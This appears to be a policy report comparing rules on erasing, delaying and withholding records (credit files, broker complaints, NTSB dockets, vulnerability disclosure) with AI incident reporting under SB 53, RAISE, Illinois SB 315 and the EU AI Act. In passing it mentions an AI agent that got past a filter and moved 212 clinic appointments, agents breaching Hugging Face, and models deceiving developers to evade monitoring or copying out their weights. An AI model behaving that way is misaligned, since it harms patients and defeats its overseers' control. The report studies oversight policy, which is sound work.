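Removing old defaults from Swedish credit records may have helped people find work. Bos and Liberman matched credit and employment data and found that people whose defaults disappeared earlier were more likely to have a job and had higher incomes. Employers can't hold a default against someone if they can't see it. In the United States, researchers who matched bankruptcies to tax records found that borrowing rose when a bankruptcy came off the credit report, but employment and earnings didn't change. Both results could be right, because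 they come from different kinds of record and different job markets, but expiry can't be relied on to get people into work.

Chile provides the best evidence on people who had no bad record to remove. In 2012, Chilean credit bureaus had to stop reporting past defaults for 2.8 million people who owed relatively small amounts, about 67 percent of borrowers in default, according to Zimmerman in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*.

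Before 2012, a bank could distinguish between two applicants with similar incomes and short borrowing histories if one had defaulted on a small loan the previous year. Once it no longer could, it had to treat both as moderately risky, so the defaulter looked safer than before and the other applicant looked riskier.

In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used the deleted data to work out whose predicted risk had gone up or down, then compared how each group's borrowing changed. People who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4 percent less, and people who now looked safer borrowed 11.8 percent more. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent, evidently because the people who now looked riskier had been borrowing far more. Among people with no default, apparent risk rose most for poorer people with short borrowing histories. When the researchers put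 these results into a model of the credit market, the deletion made borrowers and lenders worse off overall under several assumptions about how banks set prices.

When Chile wiped credit histories, defaulters got more credit, as the policy intended, but very similar people who had kept up their payments were hurt. This doesn't quite fit the lesson that Zimmerman, one of the co-authors, draws in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, that hiding information often hurts the people it is supposed to help.

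A similar pattern followed in the US after credit bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies from everyone's reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that a year later, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt each rose by 6 percent. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted from groups in which the records were common to groups in which they were rare.

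Total lending rose in Sweden and fell in Chile. One possible reason is that Sweden changed a standing rule, while Chile deleted many existing default records at once. Under a standing rule, borrowers can respond by taking more care after a default, because they know when their file will be clean and will then have a good record to lose. A surprise deletion gives them no such reason beforehand. Elul and Gottardi's argument for forgetting relies on a standing rule, so the Chilean result doesn't test it directly, but it is a reason for caution about one-off amnesties.

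### Brokers who had complaints erased

A broker can ask an arbitrator to expunge a complaint from BrokerCheck, but the complaint's age is not a ground for removing it. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), the arbitrator has to find that the information is false, clearly erroneous or factually impossible, or that the broker wasn't involved. FINRA adds that expungement was supposed to be an extraordinary remedy.

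Financial advisers with past misconduct are more likely than their peers to offend again. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that 7 percent of US financial advisers had a misconduct record and that about a third of those had more than one offence. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hire many of them. An earlier version of the paper estimated that prior offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

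*Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that arbitrators were not removing only false complaints. The study covers 6,660 expungement requests from 2007 to 2016. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of those they decided on the merits, a high rate for an extraordinary remedy.

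The 3.3 figure doesn't prove that the expunged complaints were true. A broker who sells risky products to nervous customers might attract more complaints of every kind, including false ones. Arbitrators were also at least partly telling good requests from bad, since failed requests predicted future misconduct more strongly than successful ones in an earlier version of *Deleting misconduct*. But brokers whose requests succeeded were still much riskier than average, and customers could no longer see the expunged complaints.

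Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether erasing a complaint makes a broker behave worse. Brokers are assigned arbitrators at random, and some arbitrators grant expungement requests more readily than others, so two brokers with equally strong cases can get different results by luck. Using this randomness, they found that brokers who got an expungement were more likely to offend again than brokers who were refused one, and that their careers went better. The method can measure the effect only for borderline cases, where the choice of arbitrator mattered. It also can't easily separate a broker who has become careless from one who now has more clients and so more chances to offend.

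The brokers gained from this and their later customers lost, which is the opposite of the fresh start in Elul and Gottardi's model. This may be because brokers can ask for an expungement while the complaint is still recent, before they have had time to show better behaviour. The robbers in Blumstein and Nakamura's study had to stay clean for years before their records stopped mattering. Removing records after a long clean period would probably do less harm than removing them on request, but none of these studies compares the two directly.

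### From people to companies

Nearly all this evidence is about individuals, and some of it doesn't carry over to companies at all.

The hazard-rate method needs a lot of cases. New York's police supplied 88,000 first arrests from one year. Suppose twenty AI developers each have a serious incident and then go five years without another. Those 100 company-years with no repeat are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent a year, even if the companies' risks are independent. If developers with no past incidents have a rate of 1 percent, these data couldn't show whether the twenty developers' rate had fallen that low. A person arrested at 18 is still the same person at 25, but by the time there were enough data on AI developers, they would have replaced the systems involved in the original incidents, and perhaps most of their staff.

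Forgetting also works only if people can't find the information somewhere else. Elul and Gottardi assume that lenders depend entirely on the credit bureau. This isn't quite true even for bankruptcies, since Musto notes that a bank that lost money in one may legally keep its own record of it. People can also learn about a company's past from newspapers, court files and former customers. Taking an incident off an official register might help a famous developer very little and help an obscure one that no journalist had written about a lot more.

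The Chilean result may carry over better, because it depends on whether outsiders can tell the subjects apart rather than on how the subjects behave. If a hospital can't see which small developers have had incidents, it may become warier of all of them, including those that have had none. Well-known developers with long track records would suffer less. This is an inference from loans, though, and nobody has tested it on companies.

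The study by Egan and colleagues is the only one here with a finding about firms. Firms with persistent misconduct stayed in business alongside firms with clean records. At some of the largest firms, more than 15 percent of advisers had misconduct records. A firm's old record may therefore stay informative for a long time. The study doesn't show what a firm would do if its record expired, because BrokerCheck never removes a firm's record.

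## What do safety investigators and security teams withhold or delay?

For registers of brokers and doctors, the main decision is whether a whole entry appears. Accident investigators and software security teams more often publish some information about an event at once, hold some back for weeks or months, and never release the rest. They also depend heavily on people who could have kept quiet, so their rules have to give those people a reason to speak.

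### One plane crash, several rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and puts its evidence on each one in a public file called a docket. Under section 1114 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, anyone who asks for a particular record can normally get a copy at reasonable cost, but there are exceptions for certain kinds of evidence.

| Part of the file | Category | When the public can see it |
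|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, such as maintenance logs | Always public | On request, unless another law protects them |
| Cockpit voice or video recording | Never public | Never |
| Parts of the cockpit transcript that the NTSB finds relevant | Conditionally public | At the public hearing or, if there is none, when most of the other factual reports enter the docket |
| Rest of the transcript | Never public | Never |
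| Relevant still images from cockpit video | Conditionally public | Same as the transcript, once the NTSB has hidden anything that readily identifies a person |
| Trade secrets | Conditionally public | When release would protect health and safety |
| Records of a foreign investigation that the NTSB took part in | Conditionally public | When the other country issues its final report or two years after the accident, whichever is first |

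The transcript rule lets the public read the crew's relevant words but not hear the recording. If a captain complains about his divorce and then misses a checklist item, the NTSB can publish the part about the checklist and leave out the complaint. The two-year limit on foreign cases stops another government from keeping the NTSB's records closed by never finishing its report.

The NTSB can sometimes release a company's trade secrets in the docket. It must usually notify the company and let it comment first, but it can skip this step if waiting would endanger people. Courts can see more than the public can. Federal law lets a judge admit a cockpit recording as evidence, but only under seal.

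The NTSB may also refer to a recording in a safety recommendation at any time. If a recording shows that pilots are misreading a warning light, the NTSB can tell airlines about the light that week without ever releasing the recording.

In 2026 the NTSB took its entire docket system offline because people could reconstruct secret cockpit audio from its public files. The files included images of the sound spectrum of cockpit recordings, which show the frequencies present at each moment. NTSB's *Docket Status* explains that people had used computational methods to turn such images into approximate audio, including audio from the 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville. By 30 May the NTSB had restored most of the dockets, but 41 were still under review, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

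The NTSB had published something that was harmless at the time, and better tools later made it revealing, without anyone leaking a recording. The same could happen to extracts from an AI agent's log, so whoever decides what to cut from them should allow for what readers may be able to reconstruct in five years.

### What a pilot gives and receives

Most mistakes in aviation don't cause a crash, and often only the people who made them know about them. Since 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has asked pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report these mistakes. The space agency NASA collects the reports for the FAA, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the terms.

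Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and climbs to 10,000 feet instead of 9,000. No other plane is near, and nobody gets hurt.

1. Within ten days she sends NASA a form describing what happened. A strip on the form holds her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It would send a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA, and an accident to the NTSB and the FAA, with her name attached in both cases. Her report describes neither.
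3. If something is unclear, NASA uses the strip to contact her.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her and keeps no copy. The strip is now her proof that she reported.
5. NASA removes anything else that could identify her or the people she named. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA passes the de-identified version to the FAA.
6. NASA uses the reports in its published findings, so other pilots can learn about the confusing instruction.

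Now suppose radar also recorded the climb, and the FAA opens a case. The FAA may not use her report against her, but it may use the radar data. It can formally find that she broke a rule. If she produces the strip, though, it won't fine her or suspend her license, provided that she meets all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that she lacked the competence to fly.
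- The FAA had not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The pilot avoids a penalty, but the FAA can still record a finding against her. If it does, she can't use the waiver again for a mistake in the next five years, so a careless pilot can't keep escaping punishment by filling in forms.

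The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The FAA sponsors the program, so it isn't an independent source, but the claim is more believable because NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter. A name NASA no longer has can't be stolen from it or obtained by court order. The drawback is that NASA can't contact the reporter with new questions if similar reports arrive later.

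Excluding accidents also makes sense, because an agency will learn of a plane crash without the pilot's admission but may never learn that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude unless the pilot admits it. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programs for different groups of workers, which gives some idea of how much the agency relies on workers' reports.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

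Publishing a newly found software flaw at once would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave users exposed if attackers already knew about it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher who found the flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two arrange when to publish. In the version that Google's researchers used for over a decade, the maker set the date. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that under this arrangement, many fixes took more than six months and some makers never fixed the flaw.

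Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws in its own and other companies' products, now sets its own disclosure dates. Its *90+30 policy* gives a maker 90 days to provide a fix, then normally gives users 30 days to install it before the team publishes the technical details. A maker that needs slightly longer can ask for 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible three extra.

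| Situation | When the fix reaches users | When Google publishes the details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ordinary flaw | Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Ordinary flaw, extra time granted | Day 100 | Day 120 |
| Ordinary flaw, no extra time | Not by day 90 | Day 90 |
| Attackers already using it | Day 5 | Day 35 |
| Attackers already using it, extra time granted | Day 9 | Day 37 |
| Attackers already using it, no extra time | Not by day 7 | Day 7 |

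A maker that misses its deadline to fix a flaw loses the 30-day wait before publication, so the flaw becomes public sooner than if the maker had fixed it on day 89. The deadline is also shorter when the danger is greater, because if attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

The maker and Google can agree to publish earlier. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw or denies that it is a flaw, Google stops waiting and publishes the details. Google has extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Four of the ten extensions were for flaws that attackers were already using, and the makers of the affected products got between 23 and 101 days instead of seven.

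Since July 2025 the team has also been testing an early announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw to a product's maker, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no details that would help anyone find the flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Google, hopes this will help companies whose products use other people's code. For example, when a chip maker fixes its driver, phones that use it stay vulnerable until the phone company adds the fix and the owner installs it. The early announcement gives the phone company a chance to ask the chip maker about the flaw.

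Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page also lets outsiders see who is late. On 3 November 2026, it listed six flaws from 2026 whose deadlines had expired without a fix. Deadlines evidently don't guarantee fixes even for Google's own products, since five of the six flaws were in Android or Pixel phones. Two of those five had gone unfixed since 17 March.

Makers usually respond in time. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, and July 2025, Google Project Zero tracked 1,927 flaws. Makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Google published the remaining 60 before users had a fix. One maker responded 40 percent faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled how often it issued security updates.

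These figures don't show how much of the improvement the deadlines caused. They come from Google, they have no comparison group, and the two makers may be the ones that improved most. Google also concedes that some makers fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' reports.

Google argues that publishing an unfixed flaw barely helps attackers, because a typical flaw is only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. This is plausible for complicated flaws in a browser or phone, but less so for the clinic's old password, which anyone could use without special skill.

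Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that existing disclosure practices are "doomed to fail" for AI security. Companies often keep models and training data confidential, so an outsider may not be able to check a reported weakness. The same attack may also work on many companies' models. If someone reports it to only one company and publishes after that company's fix, the others are exposed without warning. Someone would therefore have to start the 90-day period for every affected company.

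### Four business days

US securities law protects investors, who may want to sell their shares after a company suffers a serious cyberattack. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a material cyber incident publicly, on Form 8-K, within four business days. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, companies must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the company.

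The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when the attack happens. If a company discovers an intrusion on Monday 1 June and concludes on Monday 22 June that it is material, the form is due on Friday 26 June. The company has to make that decision without unreasonable delay, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a long investigation was necessary or was prolonged to put off disclosure.

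An instruction to Item 1.05, the part of the form that covers cyber incidents, lets a company omit specific technical details about its planned response and weaknesses if publishing them would impede the repair. Investors still learn how bad the damage is, without the company publishing details of its network that attackers could use.

A company can delay filing Form 8-K under Item 1.05 only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can then add up to 60 more, for a maximum of 120 days. Any longer delay requires an SEC order.

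AT&T used this power in 2024. It learned in April that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. It disclosed the incident in a Form 8-K on 12 July, and said there that the Justice Department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June. The records covered nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, who had to wait as long as investors to be told.

In April 2026, five banking trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably, according to Free Writings. They also asked for protection from liability for companies' predictions about an incident's effects. A forecast made in the first week is likely to be wrong, which supports their request for liability protection but doesn't justify telling investors nothing.

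### The malfunctions that doctors couldn't look up

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. It publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers use to look for dangerous products.

In the late 1990s the FDA began letting some medical device makers send periodic spreadsheets of well-known problems instead of filing a separate report for each one. They still had to report deaths individually. This arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, saved work for the makers and the agency, but the FDA didn't put the spreadsheets in MAUDE, its public database of device reports.

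Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate files since 2016. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. The FDA received nearly 10,000 more reports of stapler malfunctions through the summaries, so a surgeon who searched MAUDE would have seen less than 1 percent of the total.

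The FDA ended the program in June 2019 and released the old files, which contained about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999.

The exemption had some logic, since an engineer probably learns little about why staplers jam from the ten-thousandth report of a jam. But surgeons can learn from those reports how often staplers jam, and the public database got that frequency wrong. The problem was also "well known" only to the FDA and the manufacturers.

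The FDA now lets device makers combine similar malfunctions in one summary report, which goes into the public MAUDE database with the number of events it covers. This keeps most of the reduction in paperwork and makes the number of events public again. An authority that keeps minor AI incident reports confidential could at least publish how many it receives, by product and type of failure.

### Does confidentiality bring in more reports?

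Before 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could ask to see the report. That year, the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. Controllers who reported within 72 hours were safe from punishment, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, alcohol or drugs. The law also made it an offense to break confidentiality.

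*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, gives the number of reports received by Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company: 15 in the year before the change, 20 in the first 24 hours of the new system, and 980 in the first year.

Danish controllers can't suddenly have started making 65 times as many mistakes, so nearly all of the increase must have come from more reporting. It is harder to tell which part of the reform caused it, because Parliament introduced the duty to report, the protection from punishment and the confidentiality together, and the figures only compare one organization with its own past. Some of the 980 reports may also have described trivial events that nobody would have reported before, and the count doesn't show whether flying became safer.

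Voluntary reporting without such a package can work badly. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that relying on voluntary reports in US healthcare led to missing incidents and data that nobody could compare. But people report some incidents readily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Pilots probably report these collisions more readily because few expect to lose their license over one.

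### Does publicity make workplaces safer?

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects US workplaces and fines employers for dangerous conditions. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, generally $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to measure the effect of publicity.

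Two factories with penalties of $39,000 and $41,000 have probably done similar things, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the second. Johnson therefore compared what happened around employers just below and just above the cutoff for publicity. He looked mainly at nearby workplaces in the same industry, whose behavior should change if publicity works by frightening other employers.

After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at peer workplaces within five kilometers, and injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

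This is much stronger evidence than the Danish count. The cutoff provides a comparison group, and inspectors recorded the violations. A fall in employers' own reports could have meant that they were hiding more. However, the result comes from local publicity about familiar hazards, such as an unguarded machine or a missing harness, and an employer who reads about one knows what to check. A report that another company's AI agent behaved strangely might frighten companies just as much but lead them to fix much less.

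### Who would find out anyway?

The Danish and American results are compatible. Denmark's reform increased reporting to the authority, while OSHA's press releases led employers to do more about dangers that inspectors could find for themselves. An inspector on site can see a missing guard rail even if the employer hasn't reported it, but a controller who briefly lets two planes get too close may be the only person who notices.

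Suppose a company expects publicity about an incident to cost it $1 million, and the fine for hiding one is $4 million. Reporting the incident costs the company $1 million, while hiding it costs $5 million if somebody finds out. Hiding it is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the company still has a financial reason to report even when the law requires its name to be published. If the chance is 5 percent, getting a report would take a fine of more than $19 million, better inspections, or a promise of confidentiality.

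Publicity and confidentiality can therefore both be appropriate in the same industry, but it is difficult to provide both through one reporting system. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim for both learning and accountability, because the people who need reassurance before they will share information are the same people an accountability system has to threaten. They suggest separate systems. Dixon and Frase would combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals, and reports from the public, which would also make it more likely that someone else reveals what a company left out.

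That chance varies a lot between AI incidents. When the agent in the clinic case moved 212 appointments, it left traces in a system the developer didn't control, and patients would have started calling. If the agent had got past the filter and stopped there, only the developer's own logs would have recorded it, and perhaps only one engineer would have read them.

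## Which AI incidents must be reported, and what does the public see?

If only a developer's own logs record an incident, outsiders depend on the developer to report it. California already requires some such reports, New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. In each case the report goes to an authority, and the rules don't require anyone to publish it.

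### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state emergency office that receives incident reports. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such law to require independent safety audits.

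All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

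If a small company built the clinic's booking agent on a frontier developer's model, these laws would not require the small company to report anything. The frontier developer might have to report the incident, but only once it found out what had happened.

The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
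- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

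The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four categories. The New York act also excludes a fall in share value from property damage, so a $2 billion drop in a company's stock after an embarrassing failure doesn't legally count as a catastrophe.

The clinic case probably wouldn't be reportable at first, even if the agent's developer were a frontier developer. Moving 212 appointments injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion. The deception category doesn't require an injury, but getting past a half-configured filter isn't obviously deception. If the missed scan then harmed the patient, the developer would have to decide whether it had lost control of the model and whether that had caused the injury. The laws don't define loss of control. Developers also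 don't have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody gets hurt.

### Three days or fifteen

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, but they differ on when that period starts.

In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts at that point "or" when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer could argue that the second option lets it finish an internal inquiry before the 72 hours begin, much as a listed company's four days start only when it decides that a cyberattack is material. The Illinois wording doesn't allow this argument.

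If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, a frontier developer operating in all three states learns that it lost control of a model and somebody was injured. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The main dates are:

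- Friday 5 March 2027, 10 a.m.: reports due in New York and Illinois.
- Wednesday 17 March 2027: report due in California.
- 1 January 2028: California and New York due to produce annual summaries that could include the incident.
- 1 January 2029: Illinois due to produce its first annual summary.

The public may therefore wait ten months for any official information, and then see only a summary without names. California's longer deadline will matter less from January, because a company that has already written a report for Illinois has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

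New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. The fines are small for companies with over $500 million in revenue, but confidentiality also lowers the cost of reporting. If a confidential report costs $50,000 in legal work and the fine for hiding the incident is $1 million, reporting is cheaper on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 5 percent.

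### What California keeps confidential

A California incident report can be very short. The state must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to include logs, explain the cause or identify the people affected. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

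Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request copies of government records. It also exempts the summaries that large frontier developers send the state, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their own models. Reports from employees who work on these risks and want to warn the authorities are exempt too. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports related to internal use.

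Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The recipients don't include affected parties or other developers, so a clinic whose system an AI agent had entered would have no right under SB 53 to see the report on the incident.

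The exemption lets Cal OES refuse a public records request for an incident report, but it doesn't expressly forbid the office from releasing one or stop a developer from publishing its own. It also doesn't mention courts, so a developer can't assume that a report will stay out of a lawsuit. But the law provides for sharing reports only with government recipients, so in effect they are never made public.

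The public gets an annual summary instead. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last one. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must produce a similar yearly report about employees' warnings.

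SB 53 requires Cal OES to send its summary to the Legislature and the Governor, but not to post it online. The public will probably be able to read it anyway, because the State of California's web page for tracking the report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to each edition. The page lists no end date for the reporting duty.

The bigger problem may be that there are too few incidents to aggregate. Suppose Cal OES reviews two in a year, one involving stolen weights and one involving a deceptive model. If the summary gives only these categories, readers learn very little. If it adds the month and the type of product, they can probably work out which company was involved, because so few companies build these models. Anonymity was much easier for NASA because it collects reports from pilots all over the country.

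The first summary may also omit the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. New York's exemption still applies when any other government body receives a report, so a journalist can't use a records request to get the report from a different agency.

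Both states will also produce an anonymised annual summary. It can include other information about the safety of frontier models, and must include any changes to the law that the agency recommends. If an agency keeps seeing serious events just below the reporting threshold, it could use the summary to recommend a lower threshold.

In Illinois, the public may get its most detailed information from audits. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. These frameworks must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

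An audit could therefore reveal that a named company mishandled an incident, which no annual summary would do. But the audit covers only the section of the law about frameworks and related publications. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

### Two sets of European rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

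For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report a "serious incident" to the authority in the country where it happened. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
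- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's list covers some events that the American laws leave out. For example, a hiring system that illegally rejected every applicant over 50 could breach fundamental rights without physically injuring anyone. The Act also has no $1 billion minimum for property damage. The provider must report within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

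None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The duties for general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its effects could spread widely across the EU, must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. The Act doesn't say how many days this allows. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to show that they comply, gives specific deadlines:

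| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

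A cybersecurity breach that kills nobody has to be reported sooner than a death, so the deadlines don't depend only on how serious the harm is. This is probably because a breach may still be spreading, and early notice can help other people protect themselves. Google uses similar reasoning when it gives software makers only seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

After the first report, the developer must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. For example, if a developer learns on 1 March that somebody has stolen its weights and files its first report on 6 March, its updates are due on 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due by 9 July.

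These reports must contain far more than California's. They include a timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. Signatories must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, so a developer can't claim it didn't know about an incident just because its own monitoring missed it.

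The Code doesn't require anyone to publish the incident reports or even an anonymised summary of them. The EU therefore promises the public less than California does, although it asks developers for more information. It has no special exemption from disclosure for these reports, so a request to the AI Office for one of them would fall under the EU's general law on access to documents. That law lets the Commission refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

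### What ends up in public

| Rule | Always public | Conditionally public | Never public | How long the developer must keep records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, except redacted passages | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries, employees' reports | Redacted passages: five years |
| New York RAISE Act | Anonymised annual summary, from 1 January 2028 | Same as California | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | Redacted passages: five years |
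| Illinois SB 315 | Anonymised annual summary, by 1 January 2029 | Same as California, plus audit reports after redaction | Same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers | Redacted passages: five years. Audit reports: while the model is deployed, plus five years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No incident records | Incident reports, where national access law allows | Trade secrets and other protected information | Automatic system logs: at least six months |
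| EU Code of Practice | No incident records | Incident reports, if someone asks and no exception applies | Trade secrets and other protected information | Incident documentation: at least five years |

Calling the annual summaries "always public" overstates what the state laws require, since they don't specify how long the summaries must stay available. The laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but set no minimum time for keeping old versions online.

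None of these reporting rules provides for published information to expire, and the state laws make almost nothing about individual incidents public in the first place. They don't provide for delayed release of incident reports either. The NTSB can publish the relevant parts of a cockpit transcript once an investigation is far enough along, but no date or event makes a report filed under SB 53 public. A report that Cal OES receives in 2027 will still be exempt from disclosure in 2047, even if the developer has closed and nobody uses the model any more.

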